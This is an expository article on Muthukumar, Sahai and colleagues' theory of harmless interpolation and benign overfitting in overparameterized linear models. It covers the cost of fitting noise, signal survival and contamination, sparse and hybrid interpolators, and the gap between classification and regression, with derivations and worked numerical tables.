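# Anant Sahai's research on harmless interpolation and benign overfitting

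## Exact fitting of noisy data and its unavoidable cost

Anant Sahai is an electrical engineer at the University of California, Berkeley. Since 2019, Sahai, Vidya Muthukumar and several co-authors have studied why a machine-learning model with more adjustable parameters than training examples can fit its training data exactly, random errors included, and still predict new data well. Older statistical theory gave little reason to expect this. The group's explanation covers linear models, the simplest setting in which the effect occurs, and starts from the question of how much worse a model's predictions must get if it has to fit every noisy label exactly. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and Sahai, 2019) answers that question almost completely.

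### More features than examples

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of $d$ features. Suppose each label is such a sum plus noise, $Y = \langle a(X), \alpha^* \rangle + W$, where $a(X)$ is the list of features for input $X$, $\alpha^*$ holds the true coefficients, and $W$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The features of the $n$ training examples form the rows of a matrix $A$, and their labels form a vector, also written $Y$. A coefficient vector $\alpha$ fits the training data exactly if $A\alpha = Y$, which is $n$ equations in $d$ unknowns.

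When $d$ is below $n$, these equations usually have no solution, and ordinary least squares finds the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. When $d$ exceeds $n$, the model is overparameterized and there are infinitely many solutions, because adding any vector that $A$ sends to zero to one solution gives another. For example, the coefficients (3, 0), (1.5, 1.5) and (100, −97) all perfectly fit a single training point with features (1, 1) and label 3. For a new input with features (1, 0), they predict 3, 1.5 and 100.

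Interpolation means fitting every label exactly, including the noise. Of the many interpolating solutions, theorists mostly study the minimum-norm interpolator, whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. In the example, it is (1.5, 1.5). One practical reason for this choice is that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, converges to this solution if it starts from zero, as *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) notes.

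The measure of performance throughout is the test MSE, the mean squared error on fresh data minus the unavoidable $\sigma^2$, so a perfect predictor scores zero. The null risk, which is the test MSE of always predicting zero, serves as the baseline for whether a model has learned anything useful.

Textbooks had a good reason to distrust exact fits. A model with few features is too simple to express the pattern, and one with many starts to fit the noise, so test error should follow a U-shaped curve as features are added. Leo Breiman and David Freedman showed in 1983 that, with $n$ examples and $d \le n-2$ Gaussian features, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the training labels adds an expected $\sigma^2 d/(n-d-1)$ to the test error of least squares. For 100 examples and noise variance 1, that is 0.11 at 10 features, 1.02 at 50 and 98 at 98. Anyone extrapolating from those numbers would keep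 $d$ well below $n$. But the classical argument shows only that a rich model can overfit badly, and Muthukumar and colleagues stress that this does not mean it will.

### Double descent and the papers of 2019

In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and co-authors pointed out that several deep networks predict well with zero or nearly zero training error, although the same networks are flexible enough to fit pure noise. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), by Mikhail Belkin, Daniel Hsu, Siyuan Ma and Soumik Mandal, combined the old and new observations in one curve and called it double descent. As parameters are added, test error falls and then rises, as textbooks describe, peaks where the model has just enough parameters to interpolate, and falls again beyond that point. Some researchers already knew about the peak. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020)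 traces an early theoretical version to Manfred Opper and colleagues, around 1990, and credits Robert Duin with the first such curves on real data.

Several groups then turned to linear regression at about the same time. Muthukumar presented the Berkeley work in San Diego in February 2019. In March, *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) gave an exact formula for Gaussian features at any finite $n$ and $d$. The same month, *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) covered much more general features in the limit where $n$ and $d$ grow together. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) followed in June. According to the Berkeley paper, Peter Bartlett had told the Berkeley group the gist of his investigation around the turn of the year.

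The formula of Belkin, Hsu and Xu also shows where a second descent can come from. In one of their examples, the signal is spread over 100 features, there are 40 training examples, and the model receives a random subset of the features. Using all 100 gives the lowest test MSE, about 0.63 against a null risk of 1. If someone who already knows the coefficients selects the features with the largest ones first, the best model has at most 40 features and interpolating no longer has an advantage. So part of the benefit of extra features is that they carry signal the smaller model lacked. The Berkeley group wanted to isolate the other part, the effect on noise, so they assumed that the true signal was available to the model from the start.

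Their paper changed considerably before publication. The conference version of early 2019 emphasized that exact fits can be harmless, and proved an upper bound on the test error of the best one. A September 2019 revision added a matching lower bound and explained how surplus features absorb both noise and signal. The journal version, *Harmless Interpolation of Noisy Data in Regression* (2020), appeared online in March 2020 in the first issue of the *IEEE Journal on Selected Areas in Information Theory*, with Vignesh Subramanian as a fourth author. Its abstract presents the lower bound first.

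### The best any interpolator can do

To find the lowest test error an exact fit can have, Muthukumar and colleagues define the ideal interpolator as the $\alpha$ with the lowest test MSE among all solutions of $A\alpha = Y$. Its error has a closed form that can be derived using only linear algebra.

Start with the test MSE of an arbitrary $\alpha$. On a fresh input the prediction is off by $\langle a(X), \alpha - \alpha^* \rangle$, plus new noise whose variance the definition subtracts. Averaging the square over inputs gives

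$$\mathcal{E}(\alpha) = (\alpha-\alpha^*)^\top \Sigma\, (\alpha-\alpha^*) = \|\Sigma^{1/2}(\alpha-\alpha^*)\|^2,$$

where $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[a(X)a(X)^\top]$ records how large the features are and how they correlate.

Next, rewrite the constraint. The training labels are $Y = A\alpha^* + W$, with $W$ now the vector of $n$ training noises, so $A\alpha = Y$ amounts to $A(\alpha - \alpha^*) = W$. Whatever the signal was, the coefficient error has to reproduce the noise on the training inputs. Now set $v = \Sigma^{1/2}(\alpha-\alpha^*)$ and $B = A\Sigma^{-1/2}$. The matrix $B$ holds the whitened features, which means features rescaled and remixed until they are uncorrelated with unit variance. The problem becomes

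$$\text{minimize } \|v\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Bv = W.$$

This is a minimum-norm problem with a standard solution, $v = B^\top(BB^\top)^{-1}W$. Any other solution adds a vector that $B$ sends to zero. Such a vector is perpendicular to this $v$, so by Pythagoras it can only add length. Taking the squared length gives Theorem 1 of the paper:

$$\mathcal{E}^* = W^\top (BB^\top)^{-1} W.$$

The minimum excess test error of an interpolating solution depends on the noise and the geometry of the training inputs, but not on the true coefficients, so it is the same for a simple signal as for a complicated one. An invertible linear transformation of the features does not change it either, because $BB^\top = A\Sigma^{-1}A^\top$ stays the same.

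With one training example, the formula reduces to $W^2/\|b\|^2$, where $b$ is the example's whitened feature vector and $\|b\|^2$ is about $d$. The model must shift its prediction at that input by $W$. With many features, it can do this through many tiny coefficient changes, which add up at the training input and mostly cancel elsewhere.

The ideal interpolator can't be computed from real data because it requires $\alpha^*$, and if $\alpha^*$ were known, there would be no need to interpolate. It is useful as a benchmark because no method that fits these labels exactly with these features can do better than $\mathcal{E}^*$.

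### What the cost comes to

For Gaussian features the expected cost is exact. Whitening turns $B$ into a matrix of independent standard normal entries, whatever the original correlations. Each diagonal entry of $(BB^\top)^{-1}$ is then one over a chi-squared variable with $d-n+1$ degrees of freedom, whose mean is $1/(d-n-1)$. There are $n$ such entries, each weighted by $\sigma^2$, so the expected cost is $\sigma^2 n/(d-n-1)$ for $d \ge n+2$. This is the noise term in the formula of Belkin, Hsu and Xu. With $n = 100$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, and with Breiman and Freedman's values below the threshold, it gives:

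| Features $d$ | Method | Expected cost of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | least squares | 0.11 |
| 50 | least squares | 1.02 |
| 99 | least squares | infinite |
| 100 and 101 | ideal interpolator | infinite |
| 200 | ideal interpolator | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | ideal interpolator | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | ideal interpolator | 0.010 |

As far as noise goes, a thousand features cost about as much as ten.

The infinite values are averages driven by rare draws, and the error on a typical draw is much smaller. The chi-squared variable is the squared distance between one example's whitened features and the span of all the others. At $d = n$ only one direction is left over, so that distance is sometimes almost zero, and the model must then use very large coefficients to change one prediction without changing the others. Muthukumar and colleagues saw the gap between average and typical error in simulations with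 polynomial and Fourier features (sines and cosines of increasing frequency). Near the threshold, the median error for randomly placed training points was far below the mean, though still above the error for evenly spaced points. Random placement leaves some points very close together, with different noise on each.

Beyond exact Gaussian averages, the paper brackets the cost by the extreme eigenvalues of $BB^\top$. The cost is at least $\|W\|^2$ divided by the largest eigenvalue and at most $\|W\|^2$ divided by the smallest, and $\|W\|^2$ is close to $n\sigma^2$. For Gaussian features this yields, with high probability and for small $\delta$,

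$$\frac{n\sigma^2(1-\delta)}{(\sqrt d + 2\sqrt n)^2} \;\le\; \mathcal{E}^* \;\le\; \frac{n\sigma^2(1+\delta)}{(\sqrt d - 2\sqrt n)^2},$$

where the upper bound requires $d > 4n$. (Corollaries 1 and 2, as printed in the September 2019 version, add a further $\sigma^2$ to each side. The paper's own definition has already subtracted it, and its proof does not produce it.) Ignoring $\delta$, the bracket at 100 examples and 10,000 features runs from 0.007 to 0.016. At 1,000 features it is much looser, 0.04 to 0.74. What the bounds pin down is the rate: once $d$ is well above $n$, the cost scales as $\sigma^2 n/d$.

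The lower and upper bounds hold under different conditions. The lower bound covers whitened feature vectors that are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's up to a constant. Weakened by a factor of $\ln n$, it also covers whitened feature vectors whose length never exceeds $\sqrt d$, such as Fourier features. The upper bound requires Gaussian features, or whitened features that are sub-Gaussian and independent of one another. Its proof must control the smallest eigenvalue, which a couple of nearly redundant training examples can push close to zero, and which is known not to concentrate for some sub-Gaussian vectors. Requiring independence excludes the common constructions in which all the features are powers or sinusoids of one underlying number. In simulations with 15 examples, the error from fitting noise looked similar across feature families once $d$ was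 at least ten times $n$, so the $n/d$ rate probably holds more widely than has been proved. Work on other cases continues, and *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) derives risk formulas for noisy data and randomly sampled Fourier matrices.

The lower bound implies that the error added by fitting noise vanishes only if $d$ grows faster than $n$. If $d = \gamma n$ for a fixed $\gamma$, the added error in the Gaussian case tends to $\sigma^2/(\gamma-1)$ as $n$ grows, a limit that also follows from the risk formula in *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026). With twice as many features as examples, interpolation therefore adds $\sigma^2$ to the error even with a million examples. Growth like $d = n^2$ is enough to make the added error vanish, and reduces it to roughly $\sigma^2/n$.

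Even then, fitting the noise adds some error at any finite size, which a method that does not fit the noise can avoid. Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that the best interpolators do worse than the best denoising methods by a term of order $\sigma^2 n/d$, and that interpolation is always the worse choice in practice.

### Harmless and benign

Interpolation is harmless, in the Sahai group's sense, when the test error added by fitting noise goes to zero. Benign overfitting, a term from Bartlett and colleagues, means near-optimal prediction overall despite an exact fit to noisy data. The minimum-norm interpolator with uncorrelated, equal-variance Gaussian features can be harmless without being benign. Its error from fitting noise matches that of the ideal interpolator, and is only 0.010 with 100 examples, 10,000 features and $\sigma^2 = 1$. But the formula of Belkin, Hsu and Xu puts its expected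 error on the signal at $(1 - n/d)\,\|\alpha^*\|^2$, where $\|\alpha^*\|^2$ is the null risk. In this example that is 99 percent of the null risk, so the model predicts hardly better than a constant zero. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, published in 2020 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, characterizes when the minimum-norm interpolator does predict near-optimally, in terms of two "effective ranks" of the feature covariance. The features have to favor the directions in which the signal lies before the model sees any data.

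## Survival of the signal and contamination by false features

Muthukumar and colleagues use an idea from signal processing to explain why favored directions matter. They study waves sampled at evenly spaced points, where they can work out what happens to both signal and noise in a few lines of algebra.

### Aliases

Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and feature $k$ is the complex wave $f_k(x) = e^{2\pi i k x}$, which completes $k$ cycles over that interval. The training points are $0, 1/n, 2/n$ and so on. Raising the frequency by $n$ adds one full cycle between neighboring training points, so $f_{k+n}$, called an alias of $f_k$, equals $f_k$ at every training point but differs from it in between.

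If $d$ is a multiple of $n$, the features fall into $n$ groups of $d/n$, and features in the same group are indistinguishable on the training data. Features from different groups are orthogonal on the training points, so the minimum-norm interpolator treats each group separately.

Suppose every label is 1, without noise. The true feature is then $f_0$, with coefficient 1, but any coefficients on the features in its group that add up to 1 fit the labels exactly. Their sum of squares is smallest when they are all equal, so each feature gets $n/d$. At the training points these waves add up to 1. Elsewhere they mostly cancel, so the prediction falls toward zero. Muthukumar and colleagues call this loss "signal bleed".

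The same process also dilutes noise, which helps. In each group, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ produces a coefficient with expected square $\sigma^2/n$. Splitting this coefficient equally over $d/n$ features divides the sum of squares by $d/n$, leaving $\sigma^2/d$ per group and $\sigma^2 n/d$ in total. This is the same rate as the ideal interpolator's error.

### Deriving the two factors

Multiplying each feature $k$ by a weight $w_k$ before fitting changes how the interpolator divides a coefficient. A feature made ten times larger needs a coefficient a tenth as large, so using it adds less to the norm. In terms of the original coefficients, the interpolator minimizes $\sum_k \alpha_k^2/\lambda_k$, where $\lambda_k = w_k^2$.

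For the constant signal, the coefficients in the group of $f_0$ must still add up to 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the minimum occurs where each coefficient is proportional to its $\lambda$:

$$\hat\alpha_j = \frac{\lambda_j}{V}, \qquad V = \lambda_0 + \sum_{\text{aliases}} \lambda_j .$$

Survival is the fraction of the true coefficient that remains:

$$\mathrm{SU} = \frac{\lambda_0}{V} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{\text{aliases}} \lambda_j/\lambda_0}.$$

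Contamination is the standard deviation, on a fresh input, of what the aliases add to the prediction. The aliases are uncorrelated there and have unit variance, so their squared coefficients add:

$$\mathrm{CN} = \sqrt{\sum_{\text{aliases}} \hat\alpha_j^2} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{\text{aliases}} \lambda_j^2}}{V}.$$

(Equation 21, as printed in the September 2019 version, has $\lambda_j$ under the root instead of $\lambda_j^2$. The two agree when every alias has $\lambda_j = 1$, as in the examples below.)

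Without noise, the test MSE for a true coefficient of 1 is $(1-\mathrm{SU})^2 + \mathrm{CN}^2$. With ten times as many features as examples, the true feature has nine aliases:

| $\lambda$ of the true feature | $\lambda$ of each alias | SU | CN | Test MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 90 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.009 |

The null risk is 1. With equal weights, the missing signal contributes 0.81 to the error and the aliases contribute 0.09. In the second row, the true feature keeps 90/99 of its coefficient and each alias gets 1/99, which makes the error 98 times smaller. Signal survival depends on the total $\lambda$ of the aliases, so a thousand aliases with a combined $\lambda$ of 9 would reduce the true feature's coefficient by the same amount as these nine.

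### How many directions to favor

Noise in a favored group also survives, because the interpolator splits a noise coefficient in the same proportions as a signal coefficient. Each group therefore adds an expected $(\sigma^2/n)(\mathrm{SU}^2 + \mathrm{CN}^2)$ to the test error. With the weights above, this is 10 percent of $\sigma^2/n$ for an ordinary group and 83 percent for a favored one.

The signal is a single wave with coefficient 1, and it lies in a favored group whenever such a group exists. For 100 examples, 1,000 features and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the formulas give the following errors.

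| Favored groups, out of 100 | Error on the signal | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.009 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.009 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.009 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The favored directions must therefore contain the signal but be few enough that most of the noise falls outside them. If the signal lay outside the five favored groups, the total error would be 1.04, worse than always predicting zero. The error can approach zero as the data grow only if the number of surviving frequencies grows more slowly than $n$ and survival approaches zero for nearly all the others.

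Adding features need not reduce the surviving signal. Muthukumar and colleagues give $s$ low frequencies a share $\gamma$ of the total $\lambda$ and spread the rest evenly. Survival in the favored groups is then about $1/(1 + (s/n)(1/\gamma - 1))$, which does not depend on $d$, while contamination falls like $1/\sqrt d$. For $s = 5$, $n = 100$ and $\gamma = 1/2$, about 95 percent of the signal survives.

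The preference can also be implicit in the features. In one simulation, the target is the constant 1, there are ten noisy measurements, and every feature is Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 0.01. No single feature is favored, but their average is a heavily weighted direction that approximates the constant better as $d$ grows. The test error shows a clear second descent.

### The two effective ranks

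With randomly placed inputs, false features usually match the true one only approximately. Bartlett and colleagues handle this more general case through the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ of the feature covariance, which play the role of the squared weights. Their two effective ranks are

$$r_k = \frac{\lambda_{k+1}+\lambda_{k+2}+\cdots}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{(\lambda_{k+1}+\lambda_{k+2}+\cdots)^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2+\lambda_{k+2}^2+\cdots}.$$

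Both count the directions left after the first $k$, discounting weak ones. If $m$ equal eigenvalues remain, both are $m$.

Muthukumar and colleagues relate survival to the first rank and contamination to the second. Within a single alias group whose true feature has the largest weight, the relation is exact, with $1/\mathrm{SU} = r_0$ and $\mathrm{CN} = (1-\mathrm{SU})/\sqrt{R_1}$. By the second identity, contamination is small when the lost signal is spread over many aliases of similar weight.

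Bartlett and colleagues let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a constant times $n$. They show that fitting noise adds $\sigma^2(k^*/n + n/R_{k^*})$ to the test error, up to constant factors. The first term comes from noise in the $k^*$ favored directions, much as in least squares with $k^*$ features, and the second comes from noise spread across the remaining directions. Their bound on the signal error becomes small when $r_0/n$ does. A covariance is benign if $r_0/n$, $k^*/n$ and $n/R_{k^*}$ all tend to zero.

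These requirements are hard to satisfy together, because the small eigenvalues must be numerous and similar but have a small sum. For a fixed infinite sequence $\lambda_k = k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, overfitting is benign only if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta > 1$. It can be benign for many more eigenvalue sequences if the number of features is finite and grows with $n$. Chatterji and Long (2021), in *Foolish Crowds Support Benign Overfitting*, give an example with a constant number of features of variance 1 and about $n^2$ features of variance $1/n^2$. If the signal has unit length, the minimum-norm interpolator's error falls like $1/n$.

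### Why sparse methods fit noise badly

Fixed weights help only when we know roughly where the signal lies. If the signal involves just $k$ of the $d$ features and nobody knows which, statisticians usually let the data select them. Basis pursuit finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. Orthogonal matching pursuit repeatedly adds the feature most correlated with the remaining error and refits. Both can preserve a sparse signal that the minimum-norm interpolator would lose.

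The trouble comes when they also have to fit the noise. Orthogonal matching pursuit reaches an exact fit after selecting $n$ features. Basis pursuit is a linear program, and its solution generically has exactly $n$ nonzero coefficients as well. Theorem 2 of Muthukumar and colleagues shows what this costs, using labels that are pure noise. If $A_S$ is the square matrix of the selected features, the coefficients satisfy $A_S\alpha = W$, so

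$$\|\alpha\|^2 \ge \frac{\|W\|^2}{\lambda_{\max}(A_S A_S^\top)}.$$

The numerator is about $n\sigma^2$. For independent standard Gaussian features, the proof shows that, with high probability, the denominator is at most $n(2 + 2\sqrt{\ln(d/n)})^2$ for every choice of $n$ features. This bound grows only logarithmically with $d/n$, so a larger pool of features helps little, and the test error is at least about $\sigma^2/(2+2\sqrt{\ln(d/n)})^2$.

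With 100 examples and $\sigma^2 = 1$, increasing the number of features from 10,000 to a million reduces that lower bound for sparse interpolators by only 40 percent, from 0.025 to 0.015. The ideal interpolator's expected excess error falls by a factor of a hundred, from about 0.010 to 0.0001.

Wang, Donhauser and Yang later confirmed the slow rate in *Tight bounds for minimum l1-norm interpolation of noisy data* (2021), proving matching upper and lower bounds of order $\sigma^2/\ln(d/n)$ for basis pursuit with a sparse signal. The error therefore vanishes as $d/n$ grows, but eventually halving it requires squaring $d/n$. Chatterji and Long extended the lower bound to nonzero signals and favored features, provided the noise is not too small relative to the signal. In their example above, basis pursuit has an error of at least order $1/\log^2 n$, compared with order $1/n$ for the minimum-norm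 interpolator, even though the signal is sparse. The "foolish crowd" in their title is the large set of features that each contain a harmless fraction of the noise.

The same problem affects boosting, which builds a predictor by repeatedly adjusting its most useful component. In *When Does $\ell_2$-Boosting Overfit Benignly?*, Su, Li and Liu (2026) analyze a continuous version that converges to the basis pursuit solution if run until it fits the data exactly. On pure noise with equal-variance features, they find the same logarithmic rate. They also derive a stopping rule that ends training before it fits the noise.

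### A hybrid that keeps the signal and spreads the noise

Muthukumar and colleagues combine the strengths of sparse estimation and minimum-norm interpolation in two steps. They first estimate the signal with a sparse method that need not interpolate, such as the Lasso, which minimizes squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. They then compute the residuals, find the minimum-norm coefficients that fit them exactly, and add these to the first estimate. The result interpolates the data, using all $d$ features to fit the leftover noise.

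For independent standard Gaussian features, $d > 4n$ and an order-optimal first step, the test MSE is at most a constant times

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{k\ln(d/k)}{n} + \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{d}.$$

The hybrid is optimal among interpolators up to constants, because no method can recover every $k$-sparse signal at a better rate than the first term and no interpolator can avoid the second. The ordinary Lasso comes close, with $\ln d$ in place of $\ln(d/k)$. Adding features makes the true ones slightly harder to find but dilutes the noise. Ignoring constants, the sum of the two terms is smallest at $d = n^2/k$.

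The authors tested this with 5,000 examples, 500 true features and noise variances of 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.1. As they added features, the error of the minimum-norm interpolator approached the null risk. Basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit did much better, although their error exceeded the ideal by roughly a multiple of the noise variance. The hybrids' error stayed close to that of the ideal interpolator, although only the ideal interpolator uses the true coefficients.

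### Denoising or interpolating

The hybrid's second step serves only to make the fit exact. Muthukumar and colleagues call it "rather artificial and unnecessary", since the prediction error of a good first step alone is already of the same order or smaller. Interpolation has the possible advantage of not requiring knowledge of the noise level, but the square-root Lasso, a variant of the Lasso, does not require it either.

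They also explain the advantage of denoising in terms of aliases. Ridge regression minimizes $\|A\alpha - Y\|^2 + \tau^2\|\alpha\|^2$, and normally leaves some training error. Now give the model $n$ extra features, one per training example, each equal to $\tau$ on its own example and zero everywhere else. With coefficients $v$ on these features, an exact fit means $A\alpha + \tau v = Y$. Solving for $v$ turns the squared norm into

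$$\|\alpha\|^2 + \|v\|^2 = \|\alpha\|^2 + \frac{\|Y - A\alpha\|^2}{\tau^2},$$

which is the ridge objective divided by $\tau^2$. Ridge regression is therefore minimum-norm interpolation with added features that vanish at test time. They absorb part of the labels without contaminating predictions.

The ridge features absorb signal as well as noise, so ridge regression cannot fix bleed. In the equal-weight example with nine aliases, suppose the ridge features act in every group as one more alias with $\lambda = 10$. Survival drops from 0.10 to 0.05 and contamination from 0.30 to 0.15. The signal error rises slightly, from 0.90 to 0.925, while the error from noise falls from $0.10\,\sigma^2$ to $0.025\,\sigma^2$.

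In *Memorize to Generalize*, Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022) reach the seemingly opposite conclusion that good prediction can require interpolation. They assume that $d/n$ tends to a constant $\gamma > 1$, that label noise is low, that the signal is on average spread evenly over all features, and that the ratio of the largest to the smallest covariance eigenvalue stays bounded. The result covers estimators that are linear in the labels, such as ridge regression, and extends to essentially all estimators if both the noise and the prior on the coefficients are Gaussian.

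Under these conditions, the best predictor has a training error of order $\sigma^4$, far below the noise variance $\sigma^2$. Above a threshold of that order, test error grows at least in proportion to training error. For equal-variance features with $\gamma = 2$, a null risk of 1 and $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the formulas of Cheng and colleagues give a best training error of about 0.0002, a fiftieth of the noise variance. A method that left residuals as large as the noise would discard useful signal. They suggest that this may matter in practice, because the creators of common image benchmarks often removed examples on which annotators disagreed.

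Even here, tuned ridge regression has a slightly lower test error than exact interpolation, by about 0.0004 in this example. The gap is small because both methods have a test error of about 0.51, nearly all of it from signal that cannot be recovered with 2 features per example. In both papers, some denoising helps, but the amount needed depends on the setting. With a sparse signal, the Lasso can leave most of the noise unfitted and still find the true coefficients. The theorem of Cheng and colleagues does not apply to that case, because the Lasso is not linear in the labels and a Gaussian prior rules out sparse signals. The theorem also does not apply to benign overfitting, which requires $n/R_{k^*}$ to vanish. That cannot happen while $d/n$ stays bounded, because $R_{k^*}$ cannot exceed $d$.

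## Why the same solution can classify well and estimate badly

A linear model that loses most of the signal predicts numerical values badly, but it can still classify well. To choose between two classes, it only needs the correct sign for its weighted sum, and shrinking every sum to a fifth of its size changes no sign. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang, Subramanian, Belkin, Hsu and Sahai, 2021) analyzes this difference for interpolating models.

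Sahai and his coauthors separate the loss minimized in training from the loss used to measure performance on new data. In regression, both are normally squared error. Classifiers are usually trained with the logistic or hinge loss, then tested on how often they predict the wrong sign. With enough features, the choice of training loss hardly matters, but the choice of test loss still can, because the same coefficients can be nearly perfect for classification and useless for regression.

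### Why the training loss hardly matters

Suppose each label is +1 or −1. The hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) separates the two classes with the largest possible margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. Equivalently, it picks the smallest coefficient vector $\alpha$ that satisfies

$$Y_i\,\langle a(X_i), \alpha\rangle \ge 1 \quad \text{for every training example } i.$$

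The support vectors are the training points at which equality holds, and they alone determine the solution. The minimum-norm interpolator of the labels must satisfy all $n$ constraints with equality. The two solutions are therefore the same if and only if every training point is a support vector.

Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, describe classical bounds that limit the test error by the fraction of training points that are support vectors. These bounds guarantee nothing when every training point is a support vector.

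To see why it reaches 1, we can write the interpolator as a weighted sum of the training feature vectors, with weights $\beta = (AA^\top)^{-1}Y$. By convex duality, it is also the SVM solution if every $\beta_i$ has the same sign as its label $Y_i$. With $d$ independent features of variance 1, each training vector has squared length about $d$, while the inner product of two different ones is only about $\sqrt d$. So $AA^\top$ is close to $d$ times the identity and $\beta_i$ is close to $Y_i/d$, which has the right sign. The other examples change $\beta_i$ by a random amount, with standard deviation about $\sqrt{n/d}$ relative to $Y_i/d$. The largest of these $n$ relative changes is about $\sqrt{2n\ln n/d}$, so all the signs should be right once $d$ exceeds roughly $2n\ln n$.

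Theorem 11 of Muthukumar and colleagues makes this rigorous with a larger constant. For equal-variance Gaussian features, every point is a support vector with probability at least $1 - 2/n$ if

$$d > 10\,n\ln n + n - 1,$$

or about 70,000 features for 1,000 examples. The rough calculation is closer to the truth. Hsu and colleagues report that *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* (2021) locates the transition near $2n\ln n$, which is about 14,000 features here.

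The condition above also assumes labels chosen independently of the features, which leaves nothing to learn. The theorem's second condition covers all possible labelings at once and allows unequal variances, but it would require about 36 billion equal-variance features for 1,000 examples. Hsu and colleagues showed that somewhat more than order $n\ln n$ features suffice, even when the labels depend on the features, and proved a nearly matching converse.

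On separable data, gradient descent with the logistic loss converges in direction to the SVM, while squared loss leads to the minimum-norm interpolator. Above the transition, these two solutions coincide, so both losses produce the same classifier. This agrees with experiments cited by Muthukumar and colleagues, in which classifiers trained on squared loss did about as well as those trained on the usual losses.

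In *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions*, Lai and Muthukumar (2025) extend the comparison to a broad family of convex losses. For equal-variance features, the trained coefficients approach the direction of the minimum-norm interpolator once $d$ is much larger than $n$, with no extra logarithmic factor. Exact agreement on general data occurs only for losses with exponential tails, such as the logistic loss. Lai and Muthukumar leave tight bounds on the resulting test error to future work.

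The remaining differences can be useful, for example when a practitioner gives examples from an underrepresented group a weight $Q > 1$ in the training loss. If the training vectors are orthogonal and equally long, this weighting does not change the final direction under an exponential-tailed loss, but under a loss that decays like $1/z^m$ with the margin $z$, the model fits labels larger by a factor of $Q^{1/(m+2)}$ for that group. With $Q = 2$ and $m = 1$, the factor is 1.26.

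### Two test errors from the same two numbers

For the test loss, Muthukumar and colleagues assume that the true score is a single Gaussian feature, scaled to variance 1. If its value on a fresh input is $U$, the prediction is $\mathrm{SU}\cdot U + \mathrm{CN}\cdot V$, where $V$ is an independent standard Gaussian that comes from the false features. The squared error is again $(1-\mathrm{SU})^2 + \mathrm{CN}^2$.

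The sign is wrong when the contamination opposes the surviving signal and outweighs it, which means $V/U < -\mathrm{SU}/\mathrm{CN}$. The ratio of two independent standard Gaussians follows a Cauchy distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi\arctan(t)$. Proposition 17 follows:

$$\text{classification error} = \frac12 - \frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{SU}}{\mathrm{CN}}\right).$$

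When survival is $\mathrm{SU} = 0.2$ and contamination is $\mathrm{CN} = 0.025$, the squared error is 0.64 of the null risk, nearly all of it from missing signal, but only about 4 percent of the predicted signs are wrong. Regression needs survival near 1 and contamination near 0, while classification only needs contamination to be small compared with survival, even if little of the signal is left.

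### Three regimes

Muthukumar and colleagues define the bi-level ensemble to show that this gap can persist as the data grow. It has $d = n^p$ independent Gaussian features with $p > 1$, of which $s = n^r$ are favored, with $r < 1$. The favored features account for a fraction $n^{-q}$ of the total variance $d$, so each has variance $n^{p-q-r}$, and the others have variance close to 1. Raising $q$ lowers the variance of the favored features until all features have equal variance at $q = p - r$. The true feature is one of the favored ones.

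Theorem 13 gives the limits as $n$ grows, for the minimum-norm interpolator of the real-valued scores in regression and of the binary labels in classification:

| Range of $q$ | With $p = 3/2$, $r = 1/2$ | Squared error | Wrong signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| below $1-r$ | below 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| from $1-r$ to $1-r+\frac{p-1}{2}$ | 0.5 to 0.75 | null risk | 0 |
| from there to $p-r$ | 0.75 to 1 | null risk | half |

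Both boundaries follow from the alias formulas for evenly spaced waves. A favored feature has weight $n^{p-q-r}$ and about $n^{p-1}$ aliases of weight 1, so

$$\mathrm{SU} \approx \frac{1}{1+n^{\,q-(1-r)}}, \qquad \frac{\mathrm{SU}}{\mathrm{CN}} \approx n^{\,(1-r)+\frac{p-1}{2}-q}.$$

For a fixed $q$, raising $p$ leaves survival unchanged but spreads the lost signal over more aliases. That lowers contamination and widens the range in which classification works but estimation doesn't.

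Inside that range, more data make the two errors move in opposite directions. For $p = 3/2$, $r = 1/2$ and $q = 0.6$, the alias formulas and Proposition 17 give:

| Examples $n$ | SU | CN | Squared error | Wrong signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.072 | 0.52 | 7.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.64 | 4.0% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.11 | 0.005 | 0.79 | 1.4% |

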